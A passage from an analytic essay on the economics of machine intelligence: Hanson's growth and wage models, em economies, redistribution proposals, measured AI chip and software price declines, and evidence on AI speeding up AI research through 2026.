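- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the goods people consume.
- Machines need some good that only human labour can help produce.

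The second condition is unlikely to hold for land or energy, and the third fails if machines can do all work. In the simple example, the first is stricter than necessary. A fixed share of the land would also be enough, because rents rise as machines improve. With half the land, the human population would be about 93 when machine upkeep is 0.25 and about 203 when it is 0.1. But people might not keep their share. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, points out that machines could gain resources through greater productivity or patience, or by going outside the market, as computer viruses already do when they absorb resources without owning anything.

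The model's subsistence populations also depend on the assumption that people have more children whenever they can afford to. People in rich countries have not done this, so the last column of the table is a better guide to their prospects.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In January 2025, Matthew Barnett argued in an article for Epoch AI that once AI can do every job, including physical work, wages could fall below what a person needs to live. Barnett put the chance of this at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

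Barnett expects ordinary capital to be the scarce input in the short run. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be an enormous project slowed by planning and permits. Machine workers would multiply faster than the capital they work with, which lowers pay in Hanson's model even if no resource is fixed in supply. But machine workers could also build infrastructure and do research, so Barnett thinks wages might hold steady or rise for many years.

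Technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, Barnett expects the scarcity of land and energy to push wages down to the cost of running a machine. That cost could be less than a person needs to live on, because machines don't get tired or distracted and could therefore do more work with the same energy.

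The short-run argument fits the 20-year horizon. In Hanson's main example, a worker's pay would fall from 50 times subsistence to subsistence within about 11 years of the first machine workers, if it fell as fast as machine prices from the start. It is harder to say when the long-run argument would apply. Even at 20% a year, productivity would take about 1,500 years to rise 10^129-fold. Resource limits could matter much sooner, but the calculation gives no reason to expect them within a century, so the 2 in 3 estimate rests mainly on judgement.

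Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if machines are better at every job, total output is highest when people do the work in which they are least far behind. Barnett accepts this but points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular level of pay. People might always be able to find work, but their wages might not buy enough food.

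A more serious reply is that wages need not fall at all. The next table compares three production functions from Trammell. Human labour is fixed at one unit, and K is the amount of capital, including robots.

| Capital | Wage if Y = (√K + √L)² | Wage if Y = K + L | Wage if Y = √(K + L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.005 |

In all three cases, machines can produce everything without people, and labour's share of output falls to 1% or less. In the first, people and machines are imperfect substitutes, so more machines raise wages. In the second, they are perfect substitutes, and wages stay constant. Wages collapse only in the third, where people and machines are perfect substitutes and returns diminish.

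Trammell uses this to answer the common worry that no one would pay a person a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. With constant returns, the kilowatt-hour becomes as valuable as the work it can do. Power companies earn more, but the worker doesn't earn less, so a low energy requirement doesn't imply a low wage. Wages would be low only if the resources that people and machines both use became scarce, and natural resources currently earn only a small share of income.

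Barnett replied in a comment on Trammell's article that these were almost exactly the conditions in the original argument. The two economists disagree less about the theory than about how likely the conditions are. Trammell suggested that he was the more pessimistic of the two overall, because investors might move capital from the tools people use to robots.

### Brain emulations

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which machines are consumers with human minds. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Firms can copy an em as easily as a file, so the number of workers can grow as fast as factories make computers.

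In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that competition will lower wages to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs an em. Extra pay for talent would mostly disappear, since the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as the best janitor. Firms would still pay more for jobs that need costly training. The prediction holds only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and ems do not organise against competition.

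"Near subsistence" could describe very different standards of living. Peter McCluskey, reviewing *The Age of Em*, asks whether ems would earn 1% or 50% more than they need, and thinks Hanson hints at the higher figure. An em can also reduce the income it needs far more than a person can, because the cost of running it is roughly proportional to its speed. An em that retires and runs at a thousandth of its working speed needs only about a thousandth of the income.

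Hanson expects the em economy to double every month, which would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. In the 2001 model it doubles every 18 months, because fixed resources create strong diminishing returns. In the book, labour and capital grow together while natural resources are still plentiful. Caplan's longer review on Econlib quotes two arguments for this pace:

- A 3D printer can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, it could copy itself in about a week, and if they took ten times as long, in five weeks.
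- If growth speeds up by about as much as it did with the arrival of farming or industry, the economy will double every week to every month.

Neither argument is strong evidence for a doubling time of one month. An economy also has to copy its mines, power stations and chip factories, which are far harder to build than a printer. With the figures in Hanson's *IEEE Spectrum* article, the historical argument speeds up a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250, which gives three weeks to three months.

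Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules, resource shortages or any essential task that ems do badly could be enough to prevent such growth, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people could have made the same objection before farming or industry, and that obstacles delayed those changes without preventing them. He adds that a city or nation that removed the obstacles first might quickly dominate the rest. This is a good reply to the claim that very fast growth is impossible, but it does little to support a particular rate. If energy use grew in line with output, twelve monthly doublings would raise it to about the level of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two.

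Caplan also argues that employers who can choose whom to copy might choose docile workaholics, in which case much of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would be wrong. He adds that employers might threaten ems with pain, as slave states have done. Hanson answers that workers have varied greatly in obedience and working hours through history without becoming unrecognisable, and that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. If he is right, an em's consumption would depend partly on what makes it productive, as well as on the cost of its hardware.

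Ordinary people in Hanson's book mostly live comfortably on their investments. He hopes that ems will respect this property because they rely on the same laws and financial systems. Caplan objects that ems would experience millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40%. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 years of their own time, there would be 40 generations and the chance would be 18%, which is still very high. Hanson answers that the book offers only "a reasonable hope", and says little about what would happen after the em era.

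### Living off capital

Despite these disagreements, Caplan says in another Econlib post that he and Hanson both expect people to consume far more than they need to survive, while a much larger number of machines earn only enough to subsist. His slogan for this was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing populations to become richer. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that the slogan really means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which was Karl Marx's forecast. The reply is correct about people who own nothing. In a book passage that Caplan discusses in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson says that people without assets, charity or government support would probably starve, and Caplan agrees.

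Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible, argue in *Life after work* that most people would nevertheless become much richer. They point out that most families in rich countries already own some assets, such as a house or a pension, and that governments have spent a growing share of output on social programmes for a century. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. That would cost about $40 trillion, or roughly an eighth of that larger output.

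Barnett and colleagues compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. The example shows that a small group can live very well from other people's work if it has a legal claim to the country's wealth, but not that the group would keep this claim if the workers were more capable than the group itself.

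Redistribution might become easier. Hanson and Trammell both argue that taxes on wages discourage work, but that this matters little when wages are a negligible part of income. Trammell thinks full automation could lead to so much redistribution that income inequality shrinks. Taxes on capital could still slow growth by discouraging investment, though a tax on land would not reduce the amount of land.

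The political case against relying on transfers is that governments have supported their citizens partly because they needed their labour. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe how industry brought workers together in cities and made it worth teaching them to read, which also helped them organise and strike, but strikes are no threat once labour is worthless. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* makes the related argument that owning the capital would not keep people in control of an economy run by AI.

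Trammell and Ho think the political argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already supports large groups whose labour earns little, especially the elderly. But they understand why people might want a stronger guarantee than the goodwill of future taxpayers, and they rank proposals by how much control each gives people over capital:

| Proposal | What people receive | Control over capital |
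|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Only through voting, taxes and regulation |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | Through the state as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares in companies | Directly, as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and devices that can shut down particular machines | Physical as well as legal |

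The last proposal would let people switch off machines, much as workers can now withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho include it to illustrate the principle and warn of immense risks if it were done badly. They also see a case for giving people cash and letting them decide how much capital to buy. But people might save too little, or a few owners might gain dangerous power.

Even with secure property rights, people's share of wealth could shrink. Hanson expects them to invest less well than ems and to spend more of what they earn. Caplan disagrees because he expects people to own all the ems and ems to own nothing. But a few people could end up with nearly all the wealth if the rest sold their shares.

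People can grow richer even as their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose total wealth grows 45% a year, as output does in Hanson's main example, and most people's wealth grows only 40%. After 14 years their share has halved, but their wealth has risen about 270-fold, and they can buy far more of anything that machines can make. If land earns a constant share of output, however, rents rise about 540-fold, so they can afford only half as much land. Food and housing need land, so people could eventually struggle to afford both while their wealth was still growing rapidly.

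Korinek suggests three policies for this situation. Governments could guarantee everyone a subsistence income, steer technology in directions that leave more for people, or create a "human reservation" that gives people restricted rights to scarce resources. If owners could not sell these rights, rising land prices would not force them off the land, though they could not profit from the rise either.

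## Measured machine prices, machine numbers and growth

The growth rate in Hanson's model depends heavily on d, the rate at which machines get cheaper. Hanson assumed in 2001 that their price would halve every two years, a fall of 29% a year. This was cautious at the time. In US government data that Thompson and colleagues reproduce, the price of microprocessors of a given quality fell 48% a year from 1994 to 2004. The decline then slowed to 29% a year from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013. These figures are uncertain because adjusting prices for quality is hard, but by 2013 the decline Hanson assumed looked too fast.

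### Three ways to measure the price

Computing power from AI chips has since become cheaper at about the rate Hanson assumed. Epoch AI divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by their total cost, adjusted for inflation. This ratio rose 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 36% to 66%. The price per unit of computing power therefore fell by about a third each year.

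Most of that improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the trend could depend heavily on one good generation. But the rate is also 49% a year over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016.

Hanson's machine price is the cost of making a machine, whereas most of Epoch AI's prices include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e chip provides about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its suppliers. If Nvidia's profit margins shrank, chip prices could fall faster than production costs for a while.

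Better software also makes machine labour cheaper, because the same chip can do more work. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. That is about threefold a year, the rate used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). But a company can train a model once and run many copies, so the cost of training resembles the cost of designing a machine. Hanson's price is the cost of one more machine, which depends on how much computing power a copy needs to run. Tadepalli's central estimate is that the efficiency of running a given task improves 2.5-fold a year.

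The third measure is what customers pay for a model of fixed ability. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of ability, prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so they may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices usually fall five- to tenfold a year. It also cites a study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

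Cheaper chips and more efficient software would together lower the cost of a fixed task by a factor of about 3.7 a year (1.49 × 2.5). Prices to customers have mostly fallen faster than that. One reason is competition, which can lower prices only until sellers' profit margins reach zero. Another is that developers may train small models to do well on the kind of question in a well-known test, which would make the price of passing the test fall faster than the price of useful work.

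The combined figure of 3.7 is therefore probably the closest to Hanson's machine price for work done on a computer. It holds the work constant, as a unit of labour requires, and leaves out changes in profit margins. But no AI system can yet do everything a worker does, so this figure is the price of certain tasks, not of a whole worker.

### Measured prices in Hanson's formula

The next table shows the results of Hanson's two growth formulas at these rates, with the other numbers unchanged from the main example. The second column shows the percentage by which output per intelligence falls each year.

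| Price used | Yearly fall in price | Growth before machine intelligence | Growth with machine intelligence | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors, 2008–2013 | 8% | 3.2% | 14% | 5 years |
| Hanson's assumption | 29% | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| AI chips since 2023 | 33% | 4.5% | 51% | 16 months |
| AI chips and more efficient software | 73% | 8.3% | 159% | 5 months |
| AI services, fivefold a year | 80% | 9.6% | 193% | 4 months |
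| AI services, tenfold a year | 90% | 12.5% | 275% | 3 months |

Even the slowest rate would more than quadruple growth. The rate for AI chips gives a result close to Hanson's, and Epoch AI's 90% range for that rate gives growth of 40–64%.

The last three rows need more caution. The formula implies that if all computers were getting cheaper that fast, the world economy would already be growing 8–12% a year, but the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026. AI services are still a small part of computing, and much of the rest has not had the same software improvements.

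A machine that replaces a manual worker also needs a body. Suppose a robot's computing equipment and body each cost $50,000, and each year the price of the equipment falls by a factor of 3.7 while the price of the body falls by 8%.

| Year | Computing | Body | Total | Fall in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | |
| 1 | $13,500 | $46,000 | $59,500 | 40% |
| 3 | $1,000 | $38,900 | $39,900 | 13% |
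| 5 | $70 | $33,000 | $33,000 | 8% |

By the fifth year nearly all of the robot's cost is in its body, so its price falls only as fast as the body's. If most machine workers were robots like this, the first row of the growth table would be a better long-run guide than the last three, though growth would still be much faster than it is today.

### How many machines there are

In Hanson's model, the number of machines grows at g + d once they can do all work. With the measured price of AI chips, this rate is 51% plus 40%, or 2.5-fold growth a year. AI chip sales already grow this fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after rising about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data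 Explorer* puts the stock at more than 15 million times the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The match is a coincidence, because the causes are different. In Hanson's model, investors buy more machines each year because the whole economy is growing, whereas at present they are buying more because they spend a rising share of output on machines. According to Epoch AI's price data, spending on AI chips rose 56% in a year, from $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The later figure is equivalent to $240 billion a year, just under 1% of US output. If spending kept growing at 56% a year while US output grew at 2%, spending would equal all US output in about 11 years. Growth in spending must therefore slow well before then unless output grows faster.

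Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The totals are also approximate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, they include delivered chips that may not yet be running, do not subtract retired chips, and rely on each chip's theoretical peak speed.

The growth in chip capacity also shows which rows of the growth table are feasible. For output to grow 159% a year, as it does with more efficient software, chip capacity would have to grow more than sevenfold a year. Suppose instead that it keeps growing 2.5-fold while software efficiency also improves 2.5-fold. Machine labour then grows at a continuous rate of 183%, and if machines do all the work,

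g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 1.83) / (1 − 0.5) = 101%

Output would double about every eight months. This calculation starts from the number of machines instead of their price, so it doesn't assume that chip factories can meet any demand, but it still assumes that chips are the only machines in short supply. A large data centre takes about two years to build. At the present rate, chip capacity grows about sixfold in that time, so buildings and power supplies could easily fall behind.

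### From chips to workers

Estimating how many workers a stock of chips is equivalent to is much less certain than counting the chips. Trammell and Korinek's figure of 10 million virtual researchers for Nvidia's chips in early 2026 assumes that software is as capable and efficient as the brain. They divide the chips' computing capacity, about 10^22 operations a second, by the brain's, perhaps 10^15.

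If the brain does 10^18 operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range, the same chips could run only 10,000 researchers. Chips also rarely reach their peak speed. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's computers run models at 5–30% of peak speed, which would reduce 10 million researchers to between 0.5 and 3 million.

Other evidence suggests that the figure is too low. For tasks that GPT-5 can do, Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of digital workers is about 70 times its estimate based on the brain's computing power, so today's software seems to need much less computing power than a brain for some tasks. For tasks the software can't do, the number of digital workers is zero, no matter how many chips there are. The assumption about the brain combines these two cases in one number.

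The cost per token also depends on the length of the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They could have produced 20 billion if each request contained 8,000 tokens of background material, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. An AI researcher that needs the background of a long project for each request could therefore cost 40 times as much per token as a chatbot that answers short questions.

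Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company has enough computing power to run between 2 and 200 million expert-level AI researchers. They assume these researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The first systems to reach a new level of ability have often been expensive, so the number could be much lower at first and then rise quickly.

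*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with 4% a year for human researchers, and describes AI effort as growing at least 600 times faster. The 600 comes from dividing a 2,400% increase by a 4% increase; using continuous growth rates, the ratio is about 80. Either way, AI research effort would soon overtake human effort if the two were close to equal, but the growth rates don't show how close they are now.

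### Could the need for compute delay automation?

Thompson and colleagues argue that automating all work could take a long time even after engineers know how to do it, because the computing could cost too much. Their main example is ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether AI can work out and apply rules it did not see in training. In August 2025 the best AI score was 16%, compared with an average of 62% for people, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. They infer that matching people on such tasks might take many orders of magnitude more compute.

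This example is out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. The world's stock of AI chips had grown only about fourfold since August 2025, so AI overtook people on the test without a vast expansion of hardware. The argument about cost also depends on how much the system spent on each puzzle, which the score doesn't show.

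Thompson and colleagues also point out that chip makers are approaching the physical limits of miniaturisation and that algorithms have theoretical limits of their own. Neither limit has yet slowed the fall in the price of AI. How long the delay lasts depends on that price. Suppose wages stay constant and a machine can do a certain job but costs a thousand times too much to replace a worker. At the 8% rate for microprocessors, the machine would take 83 years to become worth using, compared with 17 years at the rate for AI chips and five if software also keeps improving.

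A study they cite predicts a longer delay for computer vision. People would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving would reduce a cost to about a millionth, so automating some of these tasks must now cost far more than the labour it would save. The cost could be that high if every small business needed its own system. A general model shared by many businesses would spread the cost much more widely.

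Cost is rarely the obstacle for tasks AI can already do. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50–100 with a software engineer and $1–10 with GPT-5. The argument about cost therefore applies mainly to tasks that AI does badly or can do only with enormous amounts of computation.

Demand for AI is outgrowing supply, which is a better reason to expect delay. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices grows about tenfold. Both figures are rough, and the demand estimate relies on indirect evidence such as how much text Google's systems process. If the gap persists, the best models will become more expensive to use, even as models of a given ability get cheaper.

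The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, says that if one H100 chip could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price, which is therefore about $17,000. An H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, so under Hanson's condition, with interest at 6% and chip prices falling at a continuous rate of 40%, it has to earn about $12,000 a year, plus the cost of electricity, servers and buildings. Current rents are thus fairly close to what Hanson's model predicts. At $250,000 a year, a chip would pay for itself in under six weeks, and investors would order more until the rent fell.

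High rents during a shortage would protect wages for a time, because employers would have to pay more for the machines that compete with people. This is Restrepo's case in which firms have the algorithms but are waiting for compute, so automation proceeds gradually.

### AI's effect on AI research

Hanson's main model assumes that machines get cheaper at a fixed rate. If AI is now speeding up the research that makes it cheaper, models with endogenous technology are more realistic.

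AI companies use AI for a growing share of their research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

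None of this shows how much faster research has become. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, and each project needs a fixed amount of code, they could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of useful code, even if AI wrote all of it instantly. If code output rises by more than that, either researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or much of the extra code has little value.

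Evidence about the pace of progress is more useful, but the two main assessments from late 2026 conflict. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research.

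Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more compute and investment.

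Both assessments could be correct. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, and AI can most easily check its own work on well-specified tasks. Compute is another possible explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year, so METR had to separate the effect of AI researchers from the effect of more chips. Outsiders cannot fully check how well METR did this, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind was assessing itself, and its position may have changed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

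In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had earlier objected that the report relied on a small survey that was hard to interpret, and that its argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research.

The METR assessment is therefore good evidence that technology has begun to respond to AI at one company, but not that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. A doubled rate of improvement also can't be used directly as d in Hanson's formula, because METR measured how quickly models gain new abilities, whereas d is the rate at which an existing ability gets cheaper.

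The clearest effect on the wider economy so far comes from building machines, not from what they produce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. Trammell and Korinek report that Nordhaus's tests, updated to 2025, still show no sign of an approaching acceleration. They also mention a study of supply chains for robots and computer equipment that found little evidence that machines are beginning to drive growth by making more machines.

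### Hanson's 1998 projection

Hanson projected in 1998 that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which means growth of 41–100% a year. The forecast for 2026 is 3.1%, less than a tenth of the lower figure. Growth in the United States shows no break in trend either. Jones describes it as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

Official statistics could understate an acceleration in growth. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy in which people consume only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles measured consumption, but no number of horses would make people as well off as a middle-class American is today. Output figures may therefore understate the value of new goods. But the change that Hanson projected would be hard to miss in these figures, because factories, power stations and machines would also have to multiply within a few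 years.

The projection has therefore not come true by its median date. This is only weak evidence against the method behind it, because a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. The evidence will get stronger with each further year of ordinary growth.

The outcome is more informative about the forecast made by people who thought hardware was the main obstacle to machine intelligence. They expected machine intelligence around 2025 because, as Hanson noted, that was also roughly when computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap if the long-run trend in hardware prices continued.

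The hardware became available on schedule. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, or 1.75 × 10^11 of the 8-bit operations that AI systems commonly use. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, chips that match it cost about $6,000 at that price. Under Hanson's condition they would have to earn only about $2,600 a year, far less than a worker's pay in a rich country. If software could turn that computing power into a complete worker, investors would already be buying the chips as fast as factories could make them. But if the brain does 10^18 operations a second, the chips would cost about $6 million, and hardware would still be an obstacle.

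Hanson's growth formula applies only once machines can do nearly all work, so the absence of rapid growth also doesn't test it. Slow growth is better evidence of how far automation has gone. In Hanson's model of gradual automation, output grows 17% a year when computers do a quarter of all jobs, so growth of 3% suggests that they do far less than a quarter. Trammell and Korinek point out that there may be little warning in models where automated research sets off the acceleration. Ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with such an acceleration a few years from now, but it gives no reason to expect one.
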